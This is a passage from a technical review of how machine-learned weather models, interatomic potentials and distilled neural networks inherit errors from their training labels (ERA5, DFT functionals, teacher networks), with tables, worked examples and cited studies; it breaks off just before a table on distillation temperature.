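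One result does not fit this explanation. For forecasts 15 days ahead, errors against the stations were about twice those against ERA5. A fixed mismatch should matter less as forecast error grows, so the ratio should have fallen towards one. Gupta and colleagues do not explain why it rose instead.

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures needed to separate a model's own error from the error in its training data. It compares wind forecasts up to three days ahead with readings from 12 stations among fjords and coastal mountains between 2016 and 2022. GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 were both trained on the ERA5 reanalysis. All the forecasts underestimated wind speed on average, and ERA5 itself underestimated it by 0.89 metres per second.

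| | Bias against ERA5 (m/s) | ERA5's bias against stations (m/s) | Bias against stations (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | −0.37 | −0.89 | −1.26 |
| FCN3 | +0.04 | −0.89 | −0.85 |
| HRES | −0.32 | −0.89 | −1.21 |

About 70% of GraphCast's bias was already in its training data. FCN3 had almost no bias relative to ERA5, so it had nearly all of ERA5's own bias. HRES was not trained on ERA5, but it is an IFS forecast, and Chen and colleagues scored it on a similarly coarse grid. Its deficit was close to GraphCast's, so a model can have this deficit without being trained on ERA5.

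The ranking of the models also depended on the reference. Against ERA5, both learned models had smaller typical errors (1.14 m/s for GraphCast and 1.24 for FCN3) than HRES (1.31). Against the stations, HRES had the smallest error (2.89), followed by GraphCast (2.94) and FCN3 (2.96), but only the gap between HRES and FCN3 was statistically significant after accounting for the small number of stations.

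Chen and colleagues also checked CARRA1, an Arctic reanalysis with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, and found a deficit of only 0.28 m/s. This suggests that up to two thirds of ERA5's 0.89 m/s deficit comes from its coarser grid. The estimate is rough because CARRA1 also uses a different weather model.

The mismatch can also hide an error. Every forecast had its smallest typical error at Bardufoss, a station in a valley. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coarse models predict weak winds there because they represent the area as rough mountain terrain, which slows the air. The real valley is calm because mountains shelter it.

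Whether the mismatch counts as bias depends on what the forecast is for. ERA5's wind speed may be correct as an average over a grid box but too low every day at an exposed headland inside it, which is a systematic error for anyone who needs the wind there.

### Why the storms are too weak

Learned weather models predict the paths of storms well but tend to make the storms too weak. They inherit part of this error from ERA5, the reanalysis they are trained on, in which storms are already too weak. The other two causes are not inherited: training on squared error smooths out uncertain forecasts, and the strongest storms are rare in the training data.

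Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, compare ERA5 with best-track records, which are forecasting agencies' retrospective estimates of each tropical cyclone's position and strength. A best-track record gives a storm's highest sustained wind, while ERA5 gives averages over grid cells. Citing earlier research, they note that reanalyses underestimate the winds by more than coarse resolution alone would explain. Reanalyses represent central pressure somewhat more accurately. They conclude that a model trained to emulate ERA5 cannot produce realistic intensities directly, and they train a second model on best-track records to correct its output.

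A weather model can score well against ERA5 by reproducing its weak storms. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a test of Aurora and Huawei's Pangu-Weather on roughly 200 tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2025, with ERA5 as the reference. Aurora's storms matched ERA5's range of intensities more closely, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the most intense storms. But ERA5 underestimates peak intensity, as the researchers note, so a closer match to it does not mean more realistic storms.

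In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,008 storms outside the tropics in the winter of 2023–24 and scored seven learned models against both the operational analysis and ERA5. Against the finer operational analysis, the models' peak winds were systematically too weak, with errors of 2 to 3 m/s already present six hours into the forecast. Against ERA5, the errors were typically 1.5 to 3 m/s smaller. ERA5's weaker winds therefore account for much of the shortfall, but not all of it, because even the better models remained 1 to 1.5 m/s below ERA5.

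Central pressure, by contrast, became too high as the forecasts went on, making the models' storms too shallow. By day ten, the average error was up to 5 hPa in four models and about 10 hPa in the other three. The errors were the same when measured against either reference, so ERA5's storms did not cause them.

In the same study, physics-based IFS forecasts had no bias in peak wind. But Dacre and colleagues scored them against an analysis made with the same model on the same grid, so an error common to both would not have appeared in the comparison.

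A model trained to minimise squared error averages over possible outcomes, which can make its forecast storms too weak even when every label in the training data is correct. Suppose a forecast three days ahead cannot determine which of two equally likely places a storm will reach, and in either case the pressure at the storm's centre will be 40 hPa below its surroundings. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error has a 20 hPa dip in both places. The weakening grows with lead time because the possible outcomes spread further apart, which fits the pressure results.

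Philippé and colleagues directly tested the effect of training by building three models close in design to AIFS and comparing their forecasts with best-track records for 2022 to 2024. They trained one only on ERA5, and its tropical cyclones were much too weak as early as 12 hours into the forecast. They trained the other two further on the finer operational analyses, one with rollouts of up to 72 hours and one with single six-hour steps. The rollout model's storms were still far too weak, but the single-step model predicted central pressure about as well as the IFS, and better beyond 36 hours.

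In four-day forecasts of Cyclone Mocha, the model without rollouts predicted a central pressure of 946 hPa, the IFS 959 hPa and the model with rollouts 971 hPa. The observed pressure was 944 hPa.

The two further-trained models learned from the same analyses, so the labels cannot explain the difference between them. A rollout penalises errors several days ahead, when small features are hard to predict and a smooth forecast is the safest output. The labels probably do explain the difference between the ERA5-only model and the model without rollouts. Both learned from single six-hour steps, and the storms became stronger after training on the finer analyses. The evidence for this is weaker, because the model without rollouts had also trained for longer.

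Rollouts do have a benefit. They improved storm tracks and general accuracy, so removing them altogether would make other forecasts worse.

Changing the training objective can also restore detail without changing the labels. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the models lost energy at scales below about 300 to 400 km, while GenCast almost exactly matched ERA5 near the surface. GenCast was also trained on ERA5, but it generates a set of possible outcomes instead of a single average. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports the same loss of fine-scale energy in every tested model trained on squared error.

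For central pressure, at least, the training method can matter as much as the data. This weakens the explanation that *Does AI Learn Physics?* (Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026) gives for the weak winds of four learned models. The paper relates the deficit directly to biases in ERA5 and treats the penalties in training as an aggravating factor.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens when a model has no strong storms to learn from. They trained versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. From one training set they removed every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which was a quarter of the data and roughly every sample containing a cyclone of Category 3 or above. For comparison, they removed a random quarter from another set while keeping the strong storms.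 They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The models trained without strong storms could not forecast them. Their predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas a Category 5 storm in ERA5 reaches 970 hPa or lower. If a forecast began with an already strong storm, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the range they had learned. Removing a random quarter of the data did not cause these errors, so they came from the missing storms rather than the smaller dataset. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so a global average score would not have revealed the problem.

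Models trained without strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific could still forecast some strong storms in that region, which suggests some transfer between regions. The experiment is an extreme case, since real training data contain a few strong storms. Even the models trained on the full record made Category 5 storms somewhat too weak. The missing storms were absent from the training data rather than mislabelled, so better labels for the remaining weather would not have supplied them.

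### The choice of reference for extremes

Averaging does not necessarily make a learned model worse than a physics-based one at predicting extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that many earlier studies compared different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based model HRES predicts one possible outcome, which can be extreme.

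One study compared sets of forecasts, called *ensembles*, from two learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the IFS ensemble for land temperatures in 2022. It defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour. Between 39 and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the learned models.

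Those figures use the operational analysis as the truth, but ERA5 often disagrees with it about where and when records occurred. In 2022 the operational analysis contained 795,818 records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the others fell on similar days or in nearby grid cells. The same forecast can therefore count as a correct alarm against one reference and a false alarm against the other.

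Wessel and colleagues found that models ranked higher when scored against the kind of data they had trained on. WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, which had trained further on operational analyses, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against those analyses. Against ERA5 they lost most of their advantage, especially in mountains, and the IFS was better at forecasting the occurrence of records at midnight UTC. In 2020, an ERA5-trained version of GenCast beat the IFS against ERA5 but came last against the operational analysis. This is strong evidence that the models inherited errors from their training data, because the order of closely related models changed with the reference.

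At 5,778 stations, the two operational models again beat the IFS on record heat. They were compared by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record happens and 0 if it does not. About three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score was 10% better than the IFS's at midnight UTC and 19% better at noon, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned models' ensembles, a far larger share than the comparison with the operational analysis had suggested. Some of that difference must again come from comparing a grid box with a single point.

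The problem is harder for climate models, which have to reproduce decades of slow change. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, which used ERA5 for both training and evaluation, some of the eight learned models underestimated the historical warming trend. The project also notes that observations constrain some of ERA5's climate trends poorly, so for those quantities a departure from ERA5 might be an error or an improvement. In additional runs, the project raised sea surface temperatures by 2 °C and 4 °C. These conditions lie outside the training data and have no reference to compare against, and the models' predictions diverged even though the models had been trained on the same data.

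### The warm mornings in Ethiopia

Late station reports sometimes make ERA5 too warm around Addis Ababa at 06:00 UTC. These reports affect a wide region because stations are sparse. ERA5 typically has only 20 to 30 reports across an area about 700 km wide, so the 50 nearest stations include distant ones.

Christensen and colleagues counted a morning as faulty when ERA5 was more than 1.5 °C warmer than GraphCast's six-hour forecast, averaged over the region. The difference was typically about 3 °C. The forecasts were for 2014–16, which is within GraphCast's training period. GraphCast did not reproduce ERA5's jumps, but training on them may still have affected its forecasts. The researchers therefore removed the faulty mornings and checked the rest, when ERA5 should be reliable. On the remaining mornings, GraphCast was too warm by 0.14 °C on average.

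Simple averaging would produce a shift of about this size. Nothing in GraphCast's inputs shows whether a station will miss its 06:00 report. If the faulty mornings are unpredictable, the forecast with the smallest squared error is too warm every morning by the share of faulty mornings times the size of the error. At the 2014–16 rate of 7.2%, this is 0.072 × 3 °C, or about 0.22 °C. But GraphCast trained on data going back to 1979, and the error was less common in most of the earlier years that Christensen and colleagues sampled.

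| Period | Share of faulty mornings | Shift predicted by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8.0% | 0.24 °C |
| 1990 | 3.6% | 0.11 °C |
| 2000 | 0.5% | 0.02 °C |
| 2010 | 2.7% | 0.08 °C |
| 2014–16 | 7.2% | 0.22 °C |
| **Average of the five** | **4.4%** | **0.13 °C** |

The predicted 0.13 °C is very close to the measured 0.14 °C, though some of this agreement is luck, since five samples stand in for four decades and 3 °C is a round figure. The error is not purely random, because faulty mornings are more likely on days when morning and noon temperatures differ little. Christensen and colleagues take GraphCast's success as a hint that it could, to some extent, identify and ignore temperatures that were inconsistent with the rest of the atmosphere. It may have done so, but averaging is a simpler explanation and would have produced much the same result in a model without this ability.

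The warm bias might also be unrelated to the faulty mornings. To check, Christensen and colleagues drew a million random boxes of the same size around the world and kept the roughly 186,000 that were entirely on land. At 06:00 UTC, GraphCast was slightly too cold in the average box. The Ethiopian bias was 2.46 standard deviations above that average and warmer than the bias in 98.8% of the boxes. This is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for the warm bias they had expected.

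The result is weaker if biases in either direction count. A cold bias of 0.14 °C would sit at the 9.3rd percentile, so about one box in ten has a warm or cold bias at least this large. Other parts of Africa have biases of similar size. The Ethiopian bias has the direction and size expected from averaging, but one region is not enough to prove that averaging caused it. A stronger test would be to retrain GraphCast on corrected temperatures and check whether the bias disappears.

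The faulty mornings can also affect forecasts that start from them, but the effect on GraphCast appears to be small. Christensen and colleagues compared its forecasts for 12:00 UTC after faulty and normal 06:00 starts, and found an average bias of −0.15 °C after a faulty start and −0.045 °C after a normal one. The faulty starts were about 3 °C too warm, but the forecasts from them were only about 0.1 °C colder than those from normal starts. GraphCast had removed nearly all of the false warmth within one step. The remaining difference may not come from the faulty starts. Faulty mornings tend to fall on days when the temperature rises less towards noon, and GraphCast's errors might differ on such days anyway.

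An intermittent label error does much less harm to the student than a constant one. Suppose an error of size *d* affects a share *p* of the labels, and nothing in the inputs shows which ones. The error adds *p* × *d*² to the teacher's mean squared error. A student that learns the average label is wrong by *p* × *d* every time, which adds *p*² × *d*² to the student's mean squared error. The student therefore inherits only a share *p* of this added error, which is 4 to 7% for the Ethiopian mornings, depending on which years one counts. If the error is constant, *p* is 1 and the student inherits all of it.

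Removing a constant error requires correcting the labels. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) replaced ERA5's faulty stratospheric data for 2000 to 2006 with ECMWF's corrected version before training a model to forecast up to six weeks ahead. They could do this because ECMWF already knew about the error. In Ethiopia, the jumps from one morning to the next revealed the error. If a late report had passed the quality check every morning, GraphCast would probably have learned to forecast temperatures about 3 °C too warm at 06:00, and its forecasts would have matched ERA5.

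## Models trained on physics and chemistry simulations

In the ERA5 weather dataset, observations limit many of the physics model's errors. Learned models of atoms and molecules usually train on physics calculations alone, so errors from any approximation in those calculations end up in the labels. These inherited errors are also easier to test for than those in weather models, because researchers can run the physics calculation on almost any small arrangement of atoms and compare the result directly with the learned model's prediction and with measurements.

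### Density functional theory and its approximation

To simulate a material, researchers need to know its energy for any arrangement of its atoms. At low temperature the material settles into the arrangement with the lowest energy, and the slope of the energy gives the force on each atom. An *interatomic potential* is a function that gives this energy from the atoms' positions.

*Density functional theory* (DFT) calculates a system's energy from quantum mechanics. It uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which is much simpler than describing all the electrons jointly. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable exact formula for one term, the exchange-correlation energy, which covers the quantum effects of electrons avoiding one another. Every calculation therefore approximates this term with a formula called a *functional*. The usual choice for materials is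 PBE (Perdew-Burke-Ernzerhof). A newer functional, r2SCAN, uses more information about the electrons at each point and takes about four times as long.

The computing time for density functional theory (DFT) grows with the cube of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms makes a calculation take eight times as long (Yu, Giantomassi and colleagues, 2024, *Systematic assessment of various universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*). A trained network can approximate DFT's results in a small fraction of the time. Its input is the arrangement of each atom's neighbours, typically those within 5 or 6 ångströms (Å, a ten-billionth of a metre), and its output is that atom's share of the energy. The shares add up to the total energy, and the forces are calculated from the slope of that total with respect to the atoms' positions. Training adjusts the network until its energies and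 forces match the DFT results. A single calculation on 50 atoms supplies one energy and 150 force components. *Universal* potentials are networks of this kind trained on materials from most of the periodic table.

### How much of the error comes from DFT

*MatCalc* (Liu, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared ten universal potentials with both DFT and experiment on properties including the lattice constant, the width of a crystal's repeating unit. For germanium, the experimental value is 5.646 Å. PBE gives 5.763 Å, which is 0.117 Å too wide, and TensorNet, a network trained on PBE results, gives 5.762 Å, which is 0.116 Å too wide. Essentially all of the network's error therefore comes from PBE.

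Germanium is an extreme case, because PBE is unusually wrong about it. The same network's results for the other elements with an experimental value are more mixed:

| | PBE's error (Å) | Network minus PBE (Å) | Network's error (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.000 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| Copper | +0.025 | +0.023 | +0.048 |
| Molybdenum | +0.027 | −0.010 | +0.017 |
| Silicon | +0.039 | −0.017 | +0.022 |
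| Germanium | +0.117 | −0.001 | +0.116 |

PBE never underestimates the width of these crystals. The network's values are sometimes above PBE's and sometimes below, and these differences nearly cancel, so on average its crystals are 0.042 Å too wide, the same as PBE's. The middle column also reflects small differences in calculation settings, because the PBE values come from older calculations than the network's training data.

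A potential that reproduces PBE more closely can be less accurate against experiment. Of the seven universal potentials trained on PBE, the one with the largest average error against PBE (0.024 Å) had the smallest average error against experiment (0.027 Å). The potential that matched PBE best had an average error of 0.006 Å against PBE and 0.035 Å against experiment. The potential that matched PBE worst predicted most of the crystals to be narrower than PBE does, which happened to offset PBE's own error. This coincidence is not a reason to prefer a potential that fits PBE poorly.

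Liu and colleagues also trace errors in other properties to the functional. Compared with experiment, the PBE-trained networks typically overestimated thermal expansion by 19% and underestimated stiffness by 13% and heat conduction by 22%. Networks trained on r2SCAN had typical errors within 7% on all eight properties tested. Three of the network designs had both a PBE and an r2SCAN version, which differ mainly in the functional used to compute their labels. For TensorNet, switching from PBE to r2SCAN reduced the underestimate of heat conduction from 30% to 2%.

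### Blind spots in the labels

PBE's errors can change a qualitative conclusion as well as a number. In *A wrong ground-state structure of HfO2 predicted by machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues trained a network on 8,500 PBE calculations for hafnium oxide, a material used in microchips, and used it to search for the lowest-energy crystal structure. They found a structure that nobody had reported before, 17 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per formula unit lower in energy than the structure observed in experiments. Widely used public networks also ranked the new structure lowest.

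The networks had copied PBE correctly. When Tang and colleagues ran PBE itself on the competing structures, it made the same mistake, while four other functionals did not. PBE tends to favour structures that take up more space, including the one it wrongly favoured here. Their network's average energy error was 1.43 meV per atom, or about 4 meV per formula unit, so it was accurate enough to reproduce PBE's 17 meV mistake. Testing the network against more PBE calculations would not have revealed the problem.

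Mixing labels from two methods can also create an error that neither method has alone. Several large training sets add a correction called *U* to PBE for eight metals, but only in compounds with oxygen or fluorine. Liu and colleagues tested how strongly atoms and small molecules bind to metal surfaces. This binding energy is the difference between the energy of the combined system and the energies of its parts, so one side of the subtraction can reflect labels with *U* and the other labels without it.

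For 32 combinations of these metals with oxygen-containing species, the four networks trained on mixed labels had average errors of 3.1 to 5.8 eV and always predicted binding that was too weak. Networks trained on PBE without *U* did not make these large errors. For the other 168 combinations, all seven PBE-trained networks had average errors of only 0.2 to 0.4 eV. Adding *U* to the reference calculations still left the large errors at 2.6 to 5.3 eV, so they came from the inconsistency between labels, not the choice of PBE for the test. In simulations with two of the networks, oxygen came off a nickel surface it should have stuck to. Three of the four affected networks were still the most accurate of the seven on a standard test, predicting the formation energies of ordinary crystals.

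### Softening comes from the student's data

A network can also make errors in a consistent direction on materials when its labels are fine. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three universal potentials and found that they usually predicted smaller forces than DFT. Since DFT labeled their training data, they did not inherit this error.

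Deng and colleagues found that the networks made the walls of energy valleys too shallow, an effect they call *softening*. They attribute it to the choice of training examples, which came mostly from density functional theory (DFT) calculations that move the atoms step by step towards a low-energy arrangement. Most of the examples therefore lie near the bottom of a valley, where forces are small, and the networks learned that region well but not the walls.

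To measure it, they took 1,000 compounds outside the training data and sampled ten high-energy arrangements of each from simulations at 1,000 K. For each compound, they plotted each network's forces against the DFT forces for the same atoms and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means the forces are the right size overall, and 0.8 means they are typically 20% too small. For all three networks, more than 90% of the compounds had a slope below 1. The networks also underestimated the energy needed to create a surface, to remove an atom or to move a magnesium ion through a crystal.

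Training on squared error also lowers the slope, because it makes uncertain predictions less extreme, as it did for storms. A slope below 1 can therefore appear even when no rescaling would improve the forces. Rescaling did help, however, when Deng and colleagues multiplied one network's output by a constant fitted to a single high-energy DFT calculation for a lithium compound. On other arrangements of the same compound, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965 and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining the whole network on ten such calculations reduced the error to 0.125 eV/Å. The constant corrected most of the slope's shortfall but left 87% of the average force error, so softening was only part of the problem.

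Results from newer potentials support the sampling explanation. Liu and colleagues tested the MACE network design trained on several datasets. The version trained on near-equilibrium data underestimated the energy of every type of grain boundary, the seam between two differently oriented crystals, with an average error of 0.24 J/m². The version trained on OMat24, which includes many more distorted structures, had an error of 0.07 J/m². It also had about twice as many parameters, which might have helped. But TensorNet had the same error with less than a fifth of the parameters of the near-equilibrium MACE version. It was trained on a smaller dataset that also covers distorted structures.

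Softening still occurs. All seven PBE-trained networks underestimated the energy needed to remove an atom from silicon, by 0.1 to 1.4 eV. Sampling may not be the whole reason, since five potentials built specifically for silicon also underestimated it. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the physical causes of softening as still unknown and links underpredicted energies to crystal symmetry. *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential* (2026) reports softening at defects in a small piece of graphene. *PFT* (2026) accepts the sampling explanation and proposes further training on crystal vibrations, which depend directly on how steeply the energy rises as atoms move away from their equilibrium positions.

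Softening and PBE's own errors can look the same in an experiment, since both make materials seem less stiff than they are. More PBE calculations on distorted structures can correct the softening, but they would only train the network to reproduce PBE's own errors more precisely.

### Cheaper and better teachers

Even with the functional fixed, DFT has settings that trade numerical precision for speed. Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, used these settings to test which label errors a trained model reproduces. They calculated energies and forces for 20,000 arrangements of beryllium atoms at six levels of precision, trained potentials on half of them and tested on the other half. The second-fastest level took 10 seconds per arrangement, compared with 996 for the most precise. Its force errors were roughly symmetric around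 zero, while its energy errors depended systematically on the shape of the simulated box.

The table gives typical errors against the most precise calculations, for students trained with extra weight on forces:

| | Cheap labels | Student of cheap labels | Student of precise labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces (meV/Å) | 163 | 117 | 107 |
| Energies (meV per atom) | 64 | 50 | 8 |

The student trained on the less precise labels predicted forces much more accurately than its teacher, and nearly as accurately as if it had trained on precise labels. It copied far more of the teacher's energy error. Because these potentials are linear in their parameters, the earlier formula for absorbed error applies to the weighted combination of forces and energies. Applied to each separately, it gives only a rough estimate, which is that the student absorbed about 8% of the teacher's mean squared error in forces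 and 60% in energies. Part of the copied energy error is a constant offset, which cancels when only energy differences matter. Removing this offset reduces the student's energy error from 50 to 26 meV per atom.

More precise PBE calculations would still contain PBE's errors. Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues point out in *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) that PBE's formation energies for crystals are off by 50 to 200 meV per atom, while the latest networks differ from PBE by only tens of meV. Fitting PBE more closely may therefore do little to improve agreement with experiment.

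They built their commercial potential, PFP v8, to reproduce r2SCAN instead. Because they had only 3 million r2SCAN calculations, they also trained on far more calculations from other functionals, including 60 million of their own with PBE. They tagged each example with the method that produced it, and users choose which method the network should imitate. The network can thus learn general chemistry from the plentiful labels without averaging conflicting ones. It predicts melting points with an average error of about 130 K, half that of PBE-trained models. Melting requires simulations too long for ordinary DFT, so researchers could not practically have tested r2SCAN itself against these measurements.

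Training a network on data from a more accurate functional doesn't always make the network more accurate. Against 41 experimental measurements of how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, Liu and colleagues found average errors of 0.36 eV for the PBE functional and 0.32 eV for r2SCAN. Networks trained on PBE had errors of 0.41 to 0.49 eV, and those trained on r2SCAN had errors of 0.46 to 0.73 eV. The r2SCAN networks reproduced their functional imperfectly, which added more error than the better functional had removed, mainly for molecules that bind weakly.

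Another approach is *transfer learning*, in which developers first train a network on many quick, less accurate calculations and then fine-tune it on fewer accurate ones. The quick calculations can be very crude. Zheng and Fung (2026), in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*, pretrained networks on labels from a simple formula with a few dozen adjustable numbers, then fine-tuned them on DFT. Across three network designs and three sets of materials, this improved both accuracy and the stability of long simulations. The formula is much less accurate than DFT, but it includes the strong repulsion between atoms that come too close. Pretraining on it gives the networks examples of such arrangements, which are rare in DFT training sets. Networks trained only on those sets can let atoms overlap.

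A learned model can be more accurate than all the methods that labeled its training data if researchers know how those methods' errors are related. Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for ammonia in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate*. They trained one network on results from four quantum-chemistry methods, each at two levels of numerical detail. An existing formula combines such results to estimate what the best method would give with unlimited detail. The formula gave an average error of 0.017 kcal/mol when applied to the network's outputs, compared with 0.085 for the most accurate method in the training data. It gave 0.010 when applied to the quantum-chemistry calculations themselves, so the gain came from the formula, and the network was accurate enough to preserve most of it.

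Those errors were relative to a more detailed calculation, but Dral and colleagues also compared the network's results with experiment. The measured splitting of one of ammonia's energy levels, caused by the flipping, is 0.793 cm⁻¹. The network gave 0.669 cm⁻¹ when it imitated the best training method and 0.754 cm⁻¹ with the formula. Ammonia has only four atoms, and the approach needs a reliable relation between methods, which is harder to find for functionals than for the methods used here.

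### Testing a student on a different simulator

When measurements are scarce, researchers can test a student against a simulator other than its teacher. Liu and colleagues did this with about 1,000 crystals for which two sets of PBE calculations exist. One uses the settings of the Materials Project, a large public database, including *U*. The other uses the newer settings of a dataset called MatPES, with finer numerical detail and no *U*. The table gives average errors in formation energy, in meV per atom, for networks trained on each kind of data:

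| | Against Materials Project settings | Against MatPES settings |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, trained on OMat24 | 35 | 50 |
| GRACE, trained on OMat24 | 30 | 48 |
| MACE, fine-tuned on MatPES | 79 | 53 |
| TensorNet, trained on MatPES | 76 | 56 |

OMat24 follows the Materials Project's convention for *U*. Each network did better against the settings closer to its training data, as the weather models did with their two references. The two OMat24 networks look more than twice as accurate as the others in the first column, but only slightly more accurate in the second. A reader who saw only one column could mistake a difference in labels for a difference in network quality.

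Such a test can reveal errors that depend on the teacher, but not errors that both simulators share:

student − truth = (student − simulator A) + (simulator A − simulator B) + (simulator B − truth)

If A supplies the training labels and B the test values, the comparison measures only the first two brackets. For germanium's lattice constant, testing the PBE-trained TensorNet against r2SCAN (5.675 Å) would show an error of 0.087 Å. The true error is 0.116 Å, because r2SCAN also overestimates the constant by 0.029 Å. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The agreement among networks about hafnium oxide was even weaker evidence, because all of them were trained on PBE data.

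Agreement can also depend on how narrow the test is. Tang and colleagues used PBE and another functional, PBEsol, to calculate how hafnium oxide reverses its electric polarisation. With the crystal's dimensions held fixed, the two gave similar energy barriers and intermediate structures. When the crystal could expand, one of the four reversal routes calculated with PBE passed through a different structure with a larger volume. A comparison at fixed dimensions would have missed the error because it did not allow the change in volume that PBE gets wrong.

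Measurements do not share a simulator's approximations, so agreement with them is stronger evidence, but they also have limits. The lattice constants above had to be corrected from room temperature to absolute zero, and lithium has no comparable value because its crystal changes structure when cooled. A match on a single number can also be accidental. One of the methods that Dral and colleagues used gets the energy barrier for ammonia's flip right only because two of its errors cancel, and it is less accurate for the shapes the molecule passes through as it flips.

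## Neural networks trained on other networks' outputs

*Distillation* means training one neural network on the outputs of another, usually to get a small model that behaves like a large one but takes less compute to run. A physics simulator usually gives one value for each quantity, whereas a network that classifies inputs gives a probability for every class, and all of those probabilities can serve as training targets.

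### Soft targets and the distillation loss

A classifier computes a score *z* for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class *k* = e^(*z*ₖ/*T*) / (sum of e^(*z*/*T*) over all classes)

*T* is the *temperature*, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The teacher's full set of probabilities is called a *soft target*. It contains more information than the top answer alone. For example, it can indicate that a photo of a wolf looks more like a dog than like a fox. Its errors are all systematic, as with other labels from a fixed model.

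The usual loss combines the true label with the teacher's output:

loss = (1 − *α*) × (mismatch with the true label) + *α* × (mismatch with the teacher)

The weight *α* sets how much the teacher counts. At a temperature of 1, both mismatches depend on the student only through a sum of the form −Σ *q* log *p*, where *p* is the student's probability for a class and *q* is the target for it. Raising one score *z*ₖ slightly raises log *p*ₖ by the same amount, but it also lowers the log probability of every class by *p*ₖ times that amount. Because the targets add up to 1, the slope of the sum is *p*ₖ − *q*ₖ. For the teacher's part of the loss, this is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Writing *t* for the teacher's probability and *y* for the true label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the full slope is

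slope for class *k* = *p*ₖ − [(1 − *α*)*y*ₖ + *α* *t*ₖ]

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, until the student's probability equals the bracket. Suppose the photo shows a wolf, the teacher is confident that it shows a dog, and *α* is 0.9:

| | Wolf (correct) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Student before the step | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
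| Combined target | 0.172 | 0.810 | 0.018 |
| Slope | +0.328 | −0.510 | +0.182 |

The student initially classifies the photo correctly as a wolf, but the training step lowers its score for wolf and raises its score for dog. For this photo, the combined target favors wolf over dog only if *α*, the teacher's weight, is below about 0.55. A temperature of 2 changes the teacher's output to 69% dog, 21% wolf and 10% fox, but no temperature changes the ranking of the three classes.

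When a photo has no true label, only the teacher's part of the loss remains. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, studied this situation with teachers trained on pictures and captions. The teachers' predictions clustered in a few regions of the space of possible probabilities, and the students' predictions clustered similarly. A true label reduces the teacher's contribution in proportion to the label's weight, so the researchers used their labelling budget on photos outside the clusters. Because there were so few true labels, distillation from even a biased teacher greatly improved the students' accuracy.

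### Copying mistakes more than knowledge

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured how much of a teacher's behaviour its students copy. They trained more than 4,000 models with nine architectures on seven datasets of images, sounds and text. Most students had the same architecture and starting weights as their teacher, so in principle they could have copied it exactly.

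Two networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes even if neither has learned from the other, so the researchers compared the distilled student with two controls. One was a network trained on the true labels alone, in a different order from the teacher. The other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. The researchers measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the best control did, separately for test inputs the teacher got right and those it got wrong.

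One clear case was a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's text. With *α* at 0.9, its agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only about 2 points where the teacher was right.

The student predicted 58.1% of characters correctly, compared with 57.4% for the control trained only on true labels. An independently trained model will often match the teacher's correct answers anyway, which leaves less room for agreement on them to rise. Most of the new agreement on the teacher's errors must have replaced other wrong answers, or accuracy would have fallen.

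Students copied more of a teacher's errors when the teacher fitted its own training labels less closely. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos, one teacher was 99.98% accurate on its training photos, and its students' agreement with its wrong answers rose by about 0.2 points. Another teacher, trained on randomly distorted photos, was 84% accurate in training but did better on new photos (64% against 61%). Its students' agreement with its wrong answers rose by about 12 points.

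This is probably because students learn from the teacher's outputs on the training photos. The first teacher's outputs on those photos were almost identical to the true labels, so they contained almost no trace of the mistakes it made on other photos. The second teacher was more accurate on new photos, but its outputs on the training photos showed more of its mistakes.

Raising the temperature reduced the copying, but the useful part faded faster. The table gives the largest rise in agreement, in percentage points, for a Shakespeare student half as wide as its teacher:

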